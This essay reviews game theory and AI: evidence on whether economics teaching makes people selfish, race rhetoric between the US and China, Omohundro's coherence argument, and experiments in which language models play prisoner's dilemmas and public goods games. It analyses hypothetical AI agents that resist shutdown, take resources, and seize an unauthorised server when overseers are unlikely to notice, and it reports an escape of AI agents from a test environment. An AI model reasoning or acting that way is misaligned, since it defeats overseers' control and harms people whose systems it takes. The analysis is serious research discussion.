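In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had students at Cornell University play a prisoner's dilemma for small sums of money. Students majoring in economics defected about 60 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for other students. When the players could promise to cooperate, the difference almost disappeared, with economics majors defecting 29 percent of the time and other students 26 percent, even though nothing forced them to keep their promises.

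This comparison can't show whether economics changed the students or attracted less cooperative ones. Frank and his co-authors therefore questioned students at the beginning and end of a term about, for example, whether they would return a lost envelope containing $100. Cynicism in the answers increased most in an economics class taught by a specialist in game theory, less in one taught by a specialist in economic development, and least in an astronomy class. These differences suggest that teaching has some effect, but only on what students said they would do.

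Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen (1996) tested actual behaviour in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* They left addressed envelopes containing $10 in university classrooms. Students returned 56 percent of the envelopes left in economics classes and 31 percent of those left in other classes. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that studying economics makes people selfish, though a sample of only 64 envelopes isn't strong evidence that economics students are more honest.

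Studies that follow the same people over time are more useful. At the University of Zurich, students decide each term whether to contribute to two funds that help other students. In *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (2003), Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier found that studying economics did not make students less generous. Differences between economics students and others came from who chose the subject.

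In *Selection or Indoctrination*, Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) found a more mixed pattern in student donations at the University of Washington. Economics majors gave less than other students, but their courses did not seem to be the reason. Students in other subjects, however, did become less likely to give after taking economics courses.

In *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?*, Daniele Girardi and colleagues tested students before and after four intermediate microeconomics courses and compared them with students who took a different subject. They found no discernible effect on students' self-interest or on how selfish they thought other people were. The second result matters here because the argument about AI depends on what people expect of their rivals.

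The best evidence on the other side comes from *The Rapid Evolution of Homo Economicus* (2018), in which John Ifcher and Homa Zarghamee randomly assigned people to brief lessons. A lesson that included the assumption of self-interest made people act more selfishly in several games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Because the lessons were randomly assigned, the result can't be explained by selfish people choosing that lesson. But the participants played soon after learning what economists expect a rational player to do, so they may have treated the lesson as a hint about how to play.

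A lesson in self-interest can change how people play a game shortly afterwards, but there is little evidence that years of studying economics make them lastingly more selfish. If economics attracts less cooperative people, those who advise governments on AI may still be less cooperative than average, but the models would not have caused this.

### What a game's name changes

A model can also affect behaviour by giving a situation a name. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. They called it the "Community Game" for some students and the "Wall Street Game" for others, but the rules and the money were the same. About two thirds of players cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, and about one third did in the Wall Street Game.

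Before the experiment, people who knew the students had picked out those they thought most likely to cooperate or defect, but their predictions did not help distinguish cooperators from defectors. Liberman and her colleagues found a similar pattern with Israeli trainee pilots, whose instructors made the predictions.

The name may have changed how generous players felt, or what they expected the other player to do. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) tested these explanations in *Social Framing Effects*, using the names "Community Game" and "Stock Market Game". The name affected cooperation when both players chose at the same time, but not when they chose in turn or when only one of them had a choice. If the word "community" made people kinder, it should have raised cooperation in those cases too. The name seems to have mattered because players were guessing what the other would do, and each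 knew that the other had heard the same name.

This is the best experimental support for the claim that describing AI development as a race could cause one. It also suggests a remedy, since the name had no effect when players no longer had to choose at the same time. Inspections that let AI developers see what their rivals are doing might likewise make them rely less on stories about each other.

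However, the students had little information except the name and played for small sums. A government deciding whether to race has intelligence agencies, years of experience with its rival and advisers who describe the situation in different ways, so its expectations may be much harder to change. Researchers also test whether wording affects AI systems. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) did this with neutral, cooperative and competitive instructions.

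### The danger of race rhetoric

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that talk of an AI race is hazardous, as is any race that may result from it. They worried that developers would neglect safety and that conflict would become more likely. They looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration, and discussed what researchers could do. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small number of skilled researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

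CNAS (2019), an American security think tank, also warned that the real danger for each country was the belief in a race, which could push all of them into using unsafe AI too soon. More recently, Verity Harding, who directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge, called the arms-race framing a self-fulfilling prophecy. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she says leaders who believe they are in a race to an unknown finish line will follow the rule "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". She prefers a comparison with the Space Race, in which diplomacy produced shared rules. Her example suggests that countries can see themselves as rivals in a race and still agree on limits.

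There is good evidence that race rhetoric is influential. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and companies use it to argue against regulation at home, and how it weakens international initiatives. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives many examples. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill but gave other reasons.

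These examples also suggest that race rhetoric may be a result of competition as well as a cause, because a company that already wants money or looser rules has a reason to talk about a race. The rhetoric also usually involves no game theory. A senator who says America must beat China may not have seen a payoff table, so the formal models don't cause all of it.

The evidence that the rhetoric has changed China's behaviour is much weaker. Transformer argues that the American picture of China is largely wrong. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI. The government has not made a concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably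 require. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI.

If this account of China is right, the story of two governments racing to AGI was false when American officials adopted it. Showing that the story is self-fulfilling would require evidence that it is pushing China toward such a race. Transformer's closest evidence is an anecdote from a 2025 conference in Shanghai. The White House had just declared, at the start of a new plan, that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

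American policy may have a stronger effect than rhetoric. Officials in the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because they feared losing a race to AGI. David Sacks, who later advised President Trump on AI, has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. If he is right, a policy meant to win the race could push China to compete harder. But a Chinese effort to make chips doesn't by itself show that China is racing to AGI. Better evidence would be records showing that China decided to concentrate computing power on AGI because of American plans.

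By MacKenzie's standard, the race story clearly has effects, but nobody has shown that it brings about the race it describes. The experiments with names make the danger plausible, and waiting for proof would be risky because the race would be under way by then.

### Amadae's "no alternative" charge

More broadly, Amadae objects that game theory is presented as having no alternative. The Center for Humane Technology summarises the assumption as "if you don't play the game, you lose", and says it creates a self-fulfilling prophecy by making ruthless competition seem the only rational choice. In response, Amadae cites people who acted differently, such as those in India's non-violent resistance movement. She thinks a first step may be to believe that an alternative is possible.

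In *Prisoners of Reason*, Amadae illustrates the charge with several ways to think about the prisoners' choice. A soldier stays silent out of duty. Another prisoner stays silent because that is best for their team, and a third because they believe two people who reason alike will choose alike. A fourth would stay silent if they could trust their partner. The last confesses because confessing is better whatever the partner does. Amadae says most game theorists accept only this last answer, and that students who learn the theory come to see fewer legitimate ways to act.

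Defenders reply that game theory describes incentives and doesn't recommend selfishness. On this view, the soldier and the team member have different payoffs, so they are playing a different game. The theory also identifies ways to get players to cooperate, such as changing the payoffs, repeating the game or giving players good reason to trust each other. Several papers that model the race, including *The Manhattan Trap* and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to argue that states could have a selfish interest in restraint.

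Amadae replies that repetition works best when the same two players face the same choice again and again, which is rare in large societies. A handful of AI companies that watch each other closely are closer to this situation than millions of citizens are. But if one company could win permanently, there might be no later round in which to punish it.

Her own solution fits within game theory, since the question she advises people to ask themselves restates her bright-line test. She also cites *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that over 100 million Americans watched. President Reagan later said it changed his thinking. In the Center's account, cooperation became rational once both sides could see how terrible the alternative was.

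The payoff table shows that this isn't quite enough. Suppose the film convinces both superpowers that arming together is worth −5 to each instead of 1. Each now does better to disarm if its rival arms (0 rather than −5), but still does better to arm if its rival disarms (3 rather than 2). The game has become chicken, in which each side hopes to frighten the other into giving way. Joint disarmament is stable only if each side also believes that arming alone would leave it worse off than disarming together, perhaps because even one side's weapons could cause a catastrophe by accident.

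Game theory therefore does allow alternatives, but critics are often right that people use it as if it didn't. An official who hears only that AI is a prisoner's dilemma learns that rivals will defect, but not which payoffs would have to change for them to cooperate.

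## Whether advanced AI must act like the rational agent of economics

Race models describe the companies and governments that build AI. Researchers also model the AI systems themselves, usually as rational agents that always choose the option with the highest expected utility. Several well-known predictions come from this model, including that an advanced AI system would resist being switched off and compete with people for resources.

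### Where the picture comes from

The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines the field as the study of agents that perceive their surroundings and act. In this tradition, a rational agent picks the action it expects to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived so far. Economists describe a rational consumer in much the same way. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, quotes two computer scientists who wrote that AI researchers aim "to construct a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational decision-maker of economic theory. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), safety researchers typically describe an AI system that has learned the wrong goal as one whose utility function doesn't match the one people intended.

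The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used this model to predict how AI systems would behave. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that goal-seeking systems would try to improve themselves and, in doing so, come to approximate rational economic behaviour. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a robot that cares only about chess, which he said would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot would have a reason to stop anyone switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It would also have a reason to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, because both would help it play more chess. It would protect its utility function, since a future version with a different one would stop pursuing chess.

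The robot pursues survival and resources only because they help with chess. They are derived goals and not part of its utility function. The robot therefore isn't self-interested in the narrow sense, and would accept its own destruction if two better chess robots replaced it. But it would still harm the people whose computers it takes.

### The coherence argument

Omohundro's predictions depend on advanced AI systems being expected-utility maximisers. The usual reason for expecting this is the coherence argument, which has four steps:

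1. If an agent's preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, others can exploit it, by offering a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards.
2. A highly capable agent will not stay exploitable.
3. A highly capable agent will therefore act as if it maximises expected utility.
4. Such an agent will seek resources and self-preservation whatever its goal, and so will compete with us.

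Omohundro illustrated the first step with someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose an AI agent with these preferences manages a company's office lease and will pay $1,000 for any move it prefers. The office starts in Chicago, and a broker holds leases in the other two cities.

| Trade | Agent's lease afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago for New York | New York | $1,000 |
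| New York for Memphis | Memphis | $2,000 |
| Memphis for Chicago | Chicago | $3,000 |

Each cycle costs the agent $3,000 and leaves it with the lease it started with. A $60,000 budget would be gone after 20 cycles. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function over the three cities fits these preferences, because it would have to assign Chicago both a higher and a lower number than Memphis.

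For the second step, Omohundro argued that competitors in business or in nature exploit only the weaknesses they have found, while a self-improving AI system would look for every possible weakness in itself and fix those it could without using too many resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that systems would become more rational as they acquired more resources.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

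The money pump shows that an agent with circular preferences can be made to lose money. To conclude that an agent maximizes expected utility, though, the argument needs all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and completeness is the hardest to defend. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only agents that satisfy the axioms, so it doesn't show that agents that violate them can be exploited.

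Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If the dollar makes no difference, they have a gap in their preferences, which the completeness axiom forbids.

Suppose an AI agent has this gap between the egg and the album, and that adding $100 to the egg would not make it prefer either side. The agent owns the egg and $100. A trader offers the album in exchange for both, and the agent accepts, since it has no preference. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album. If the agent accepts again, it ends up with the egg but without its $100.

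The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and $100, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This rule doesn't make the agent act against its preferences, because it had no preference between the album and the egg. The agent violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences, yet the trader can't pump it for money.

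The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022. His arguments for the other three assume that completeness holds, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences. The agent with the office lease is still vulnerable to a money pump, because it had a definite preference at every step.

A defender of the coherence argument can reply that the rule is demanding. The agent has to remember what it has turned down. If a company runs many copies of an agent that keep no shared record, one copy might swap the egg and $100 for the album and another might swap the album for the egg. The agent also has to foresee the trades it will be offered, or the rule may force it to act against a preference. Removing the gaps may sometimes be easier than managing them, but that is a practical judgement and doesn't follow from a theorem.

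Gaps in an agent's preferences might be useful. An agent that is exactly indifferent between shutting down now and shutting down later will start to resist or seek shutdown as soon as anything makes one option slightly better. A small improvement is less likely to create a preference where there is a gap, so some researchers hope to train agents that have a gap between these two options.

### Whether capable agents stop being exploitable

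Suppose the company's three directors choose the office by majority vote, and rank the cities as follows.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Memphis | New York | Chicago |
| Ben | New York | Chicago | Memphis |
| Cleo | Chicago | Memphis | New York |

Ana and Cleo outvote Ben to choose Memphis over New York. Ana and Ben choose New York over Chicago, and Ben and Cleo choose Chicago over Memphis. Each director has consistent preferences, but the board has the same circular preferences as the AI agent. Many boards vote by majority and run successful companies in competitive markets, and brokers don't bankrupt them by selling them the same leases over and over.

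One reason is that a money pump is hard to operate. The broker has to know the victim's preferences, own the right goods and keep the victim from noticing. Lying is usually easier, and it also works on agents with perfectly consistent preferences. Making preferences consistent also takes computing power that an AI system could use to learn more about the property market. Omohundro's condition that the repair must not take too many resources may therefore exclude many repairs.

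Repairs can also look bad to the agent making them. To break its cycle, the office agent would have to give up one of its three preferences. If it gave up preferring Chicago to Memphis, it would later turn down a move from Memphis to Chicago that it now wants to make.

The same difficulty applies on a larger scale to Omohundro's claim that AI systems will want to improve themselves. The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that an AI system could not be sure a more powerful version of itself would share its goals, so it would face the same risk human developers face now. Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein repeat the argument in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

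Naudé accepts that AI systems have limited computing power but expects them to correct their mistakes more easily than people do. That seems plausible for simple errors like the cycle of leases. It is less clear that an AI system would remove every inconsistency, including ones that nobody is exploiting.

### Whether the conclusion predicts anything

Even if capable agents do maximise expected utility, knowing this may not help us predict what they will do. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrates this objection with a robot that only twitches. We can give the robot a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The robot then maximises its utility perfectly. We can construct such a function for any behaviour, including that of the office agent, which may simply like moving enough to pay $3,000 to visit three cities. Hodgson's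 complaint that a theorist can always find human preferences that fit the behaviour applies equally to machines.

The best reply is Grace (2021), *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which accepts that a utility maximiser could behave in any way but argues that some kinds of behaviour are much more likely than others. The question is whether an agent's behaviour fits the preferences it actually has, and an observer can't settle that by inventing preferences that fit.

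Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and later saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave, which wastes at least $52 a year. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence. But if it is trying to get a good membership and save money, it has a reason to change its behavior, and its makers and users have a reason to change it too.

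Grace thinks such changes would usually make an agent better at pursuing the goals it already has, because it would waste less. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to twitch. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure to become consistent is. People still make inconsistent choices in Allais's problem, and the pressure may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences.

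Training provides a more direct reason to expect AI to pursue goals consistently, one that doesn't depend on money pumps or on any of the axioms. Suppose a developer gives an AI agent a week-long programming project and rewards it only if the finished program works. An agent that switches to a new database on Monday and back again on Tuesday will finish less often, so training will make that behaviour rarer.

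Such training favours consistency about the outcomes that the developer rewards. It doesn't necessarily give the agent a single ranking of everything that could happen in the world, or make it care about anything after the project ends. But it makes Shah's twitching robot an unlikely product, because nobody would pay for it.

### Small worlds

To calculate expected utility, an agent must also know what might happen. The statistician Leonard Savage, who extended the theory to cases without known probabilities, thought it suited "small worlds", in which an agent can consider every possible outcome before it acts. Chess is a small world because the rules determine every possible position. Starting a company takes place in a large world, where nobody can list in advance everything that might happen.

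Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that AI systems pose little threat of misalignment or human extinction as long as they stay in small worlds. He was writing about narrow systems designed for particular tasks, but today's AI agents write software, search the internet and use other companies' systems. OpenAI agents escaped from the small world of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

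Naudé may still be right that expected utility theory works poorly in large worlds. That would make the theory a less reliable guide to what advanced AI will do and weaken the coherence argument, but it wouldn't show that advanced AI is safe.

### From maximising utility to taking resources

The final step of the coherence argument also requires more than maximisation. Shah's robot has no use for extra resources, because its utility depends only on twitching in the right way. For agents with more ordinary goals, the result depends on what they would gain and risk.

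Suppose an AI agent gets a utility of 1 if it finishes a report by Friday and 0 otherwise. With the server it has, its chance of finishing is 95 percent. Taking over a second server without permission would raise that to 97 percent, but its overseers will cancel the job if they catch it. If they have a 10 percent chance of catching it, taking the server lowers its overall chance of success to about 87 percent, so it leaves the server alone. If they have only a 1 percent chance, taking the server raises its overall chance to about 96 percent, so it does. The agent has the same goal in both cases and is neither selfish nor greedy.

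A developer could also give the agent a utility function that ranks theft as worse than a late report. The agent would then leave the server alone even if nobody was watching. The axioms allow this preference, just as they allow a preference for playing chess. The difficulty is getting a real system to have this preference and keep it.

This supports a weaker version of Omohundro's claim. Resources help with a wide range of goals, so many agents will have some reason to want more. Even an agent with a limited goal can have such a reason. In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, an AI system told to make exactly a million paperclips turns the whole solar system into equipment for checking its count, because it can never be completely sure the count is right. But a reason to take resources need not outweigh everything else the agent cares about. AI Frontiers reports that the philosopher J.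 Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's arguments in 2024 and found "grains of truth" in them, but thought it a vast overstatement to call catastrophe the default outcome.

### Testing the preferences of language models

Researchers can test whether existing AI systems have the consistent preferences that the coherence argument predicts. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only A or B as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to reduce the effects of wording and chance.

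They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Because models sometimes answer the same question differently, they gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, which measures how much its utility fluctuates. For example, if one outcome's average utility is 1 point higher than another's and each has a variance of one half, the formula predicts that the model will choose the first about 84 percent of the time.

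The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one with the three cities, compared with a quarter if choices were random. Larger models also gave gambles utilities closer to the average utility of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

This finding isn't trivial in the way Shah describes. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the list of outcomes in advance and tested the fitted utilities on comparisons they had left out, so the models could have failed the test.

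The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This suggests the utilities reflect more than a habit of answering A or B, though many answers still didn't maximise utility.

The results on power fit Omohundro's predictions less well. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI system. On average, models moderately favoured gaining power without coercion, and this preference did not grow with capability. More capable models tended to oppose gaining power by coercion more strongly, although some were exceptions. If greater coherence always brought a stronger preference for power, both preferences should have grown.

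Omohundro's prediction that rational systems would protect their utility functions held up better. More capable models were less willing to accept futures in which their preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

The experiment is limited as a test of completeness because a model that could only answer A or B had no way to indicate a gap in its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues reasonably treated more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences, but a model that wavers could either be indifferent or have a gap. A better test would be to add a small bonus to one option, like the dollar with the egg, and see whether the model's choices shift.

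The answers are also about imaginary situations, and they are averages. A model that chooses Memphis over New York in 60 percent of conversations has a clear preference on average, but a trader deals with it one conversation at a time. This may partly explain why some philosophers argue that language models do choose in cycles and are open to money pumps.

### Risk without a perfect maximiser

Salib and Goldstein argue that language models don't fit the classic picture of a maximiser, because the models learned mainly by imitating human writing and so have roughly human goals in conversation. They also see no sign that AI systems have become more like Bostrom's paperclip machine as they improved, which should have happened if better reasoning turned them into maximisers.

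That is compatible with what Mazeika and colleagues found. Consistent preferences show which outcomes an agent favours, but not how far it will go to bring them about. For example, a person can rank paintings consistently without devoting their life to saving the best one.

Salib and Goldstein don't think this makes AI safe. They warn that newer reasoning models go through a second phase of training, which selects for results by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. This resembles how AlphaZero learned to play board games with strategies that people found strange, so it could make language models less human again.

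Their other warning applies even if AI systems stay human-like. People violate the axioms of expected utility all the time, and they still steal from each other and fight wars over land. Salib and Goldstein expect people and AI systems to compete for scarce resources in the same way, with reasons both to cooperate and to use force. Whether they cooperate or fight will depend on what each side expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein therefore want laws and institutions that give each side reason to expect the other to cooperate, starting with basic legal rights for sufficiently capable AI systems.

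## How AI agents play economic games

Whether AI systems would cooperate or fight depends partly on how they choose when each one's result also depends on what the others do. Equilibrium theory makes exact predictions about such choices, and researchers have tested many of them by having language models play economic games. The models often don't play as the theory predicts for players who care only about their own points, but they don't reliably cooperate either.

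### How the tests work

In a typical test, researchers describe a game to a model in words, list what has happened so far and ask for its next move. A program scores the round, adds it to the history and prompts the model again. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) reports about 827,000 such decisions by 25 models from seven developers in 38 games.

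One of the games was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels, such as J for cooperating and F for defecting. If both players chose J, they got 3 points each, and if both chose F, they got 1 each. If they chose differently, the one who chose F got 5 and the other got nothing. The models played each other and simple programs, such as one that copies its opponent's last move.

Game theory predicts that players who care only about their own points and know there are ten rounds will defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both players defect then. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect in round nine too, and the same argument works back to round one. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

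A model that makes legal moves may not be following the game. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race game, using language models as players. To check how well one model could follow the game, they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 41 questions, some in several wordings. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always read one-round payoffs correctly. But it correctly worked out the state of the race from past moves only 37 percent of the time, updated it after another move 22 percent of the time and calculated an expected payoff 17 percent of the time.

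A model like this can answer "Safe" or "Unsafe" in every round without tracking who is ahead. Pham and colleagues did not give the same test to the seven models whose play they compared with people's. Most of those seven are newer and more capable, so they may have tracked the race much better.

### Agreement on competition, disagreement on cooperation

Affonso found that the models behaved similarly in games of competition and coordination, and often played close to the strategies recommended in game theory. For example, in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, they tended to bid what the item was worth to them, which is the best strategy for a selfish bidder.

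The AI models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. In the last round of the repeated games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano defected almost every time from the start.

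Of these three, only GPT-5 Nano played as backward induction predicts. A more elaborate equilibrium can explain Gemini 3 Pro's play, because a selfish player who thinks its opponent might reward cooperation has a reason to cooperate until near the end. That equilibrium can't explain Claude Opus 4.6's play, unless the model valued something besides its own points or didn't apply the reasoning.

Affonso reports that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. The four most capable Claude models all had cooperation rates between 69 and 71.5 percent. The developer is a weaker predictor for other companies' models, whose rates ranged from 1.5 to 54 percent at OpenAI and from 8 to 57 percent at Google.

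Google's models became more cooperative over time, while the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time, so size may explain much of that fall. Whatever the cause, a business that upgrades its AI agent can't assume the new one will treat trading partners as the old one did.

Some tests are scored on the assumption that players are selfish. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted a model as more rational the more often it defected in a single-round prisoner's dilemma and the more tokens it kept for itself in a public goods game. This scoring is right only if the player wants nothing but its own tokens. The benchmark also had a separate category, collective rationality, which rewarded models for doing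 well together in games such as the stag hunt.

### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

A public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (June 2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven copies of a model play one for 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. With all seven in one pool, a player gets back about 0.23 of each token it contributes, so it earns more by keeping its tokens. But if everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. Players could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or fine one another.

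Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in the experiment the researchers adapted. GPT-4o contributed 13.7. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, which were trained to reason at length before answering, contributed much less. On average, o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens, and it gave 5 or fewer in 69 percent of cases. The average for o1-preview was 9.2, and it gave 5 or fewer in 51 percent of cases.

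Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring cooperation and may harm it. Their results for o3-mini are less clear. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, but free-riding was also most common at high effort. The o1 models differ from GPT-4o and Llama in more than reasoning, so comparing them can't show that reasoning caused the difference in their behavior. The experiment is good evidence that some reasoning models free-ride, but Affonso's later results make it doubtful that reasoning models generally do.

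### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

A model can also cooperate when cooperation does no good. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models in a game about preventing a disaster. Six copies of a model start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every copy puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the copies keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, the disaster happens with probability *p*, and they lose everything they have left.

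If every player pays 20 units, the group reaches the target and each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) units on average, where *p* is the risk. That is 36 units when the risk is 10 percent and 4 when it is 90 percent. To maximize its average payoff, the group should pay nothing if the risk is below 50 percent and exactly 120 units if it is above. Everyone paying nothing is an equilibrium at any risk below 100 percent, because no player can reach the target alone. At 50 percent or more, everyone paying 20 is also an equilibrium.

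Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each paid about 20 units at every risk above zero, while Grok 4.20 usually paid far more. In the original human experiment, by contrast, groups reached the target in half of their games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent.

Someone very averse to risk might give up 20 units to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing everything, but risk aversion can't explain why four of the five models also gave up units when the risk was zero. Kindness can't explain it either, because giving them up protected nobody.

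The original instructions called the pool a "climate account" and said the group "must" reach the target. Replacing this with neutral wording made little difference. After Huynh and colleagues also told each model that only its own cash mattered, most models stopped paying when the risk was zero. The table shows the average amount each player paid.

| Model | Zero risk, original wording | Zero risk, told to maximise own cash | 10% risk, told to maximise own cash | 90% risk, told to maximise own cash |
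|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying its full share at high risk. When the researchers asked separately which plan would earn more on average, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also mostly gave the right answer and changed it as the risk changed, but they didn't follow it when they played.

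Groups that pay exactly the target also have no margin for error. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When one of them was replaced by a copy of Qwen3-235B, which usually paid nothing in the last round, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

In June 2026, Teo suggested a possible explanation, which is that language models play with a fixed depth of reasoning. For example, in a contest where everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects others to choose at random, averaging 50, picks 33. A player who expects everyone to pick 33 picks 22, and each further step of reasoning moves the choice closer to the equilibrium of zero. People's first guesses cluster around 37.

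In Teo's tests of the Qwen 2.5 family, a model's depth of reasoning depended on its size and didn't change as play went on. People's contributions to a public goods game usually fall over ten rounds, but these models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models gave more when the game had no fixed end, as theory would suggest, but didn't stop giving in the last round even when Teo pointed out that it was the last. He concluded that the models recognise a type of game and reproduce a habit associated with it. That would explain the flat payments in the disaster game, but not the behaviour of Gemini 3 Pro, which stopped cooperating in exactly the round where a selfish player should in theory.

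### The AI race, replayed

In the first five rounds of the AI race, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. Of the seven models that Pham and colleagues compared with them, four chose it less often: GPT-5-nano (17 percent), Claude Sonnet 5 (22 percent), Claude Opus 5 (33 percent) and GPT-5.4-nano (54 percent). The other three, Gemini 3-Flash, 3.1-Flash-Lite and 3.5-Flash-Lite, chose it more often, between 73 and 83 percent of the time.

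The agents played in different ways that these averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its overall average suggests that it mostly chose Safe at 60 percent as well. At 10 and 90 percent it played as a calculating player would, whereas people hardly distinguished between 60 and 90 percent. On this measure, equilibrium theory described Claude Opus 5 better than it described people.

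Each model's play also varied less than people's did. The researchers sorted the races into eleven patterns of play. People's races included all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

Small changes in the instructions had very large effects. The share of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher, depending on the model, when the instructions described the company's executive as most daring rather than most cautious about risk. A defender of game theory could reasonably say that such a description changes the payoffs, because it tells the agent what its client wants.

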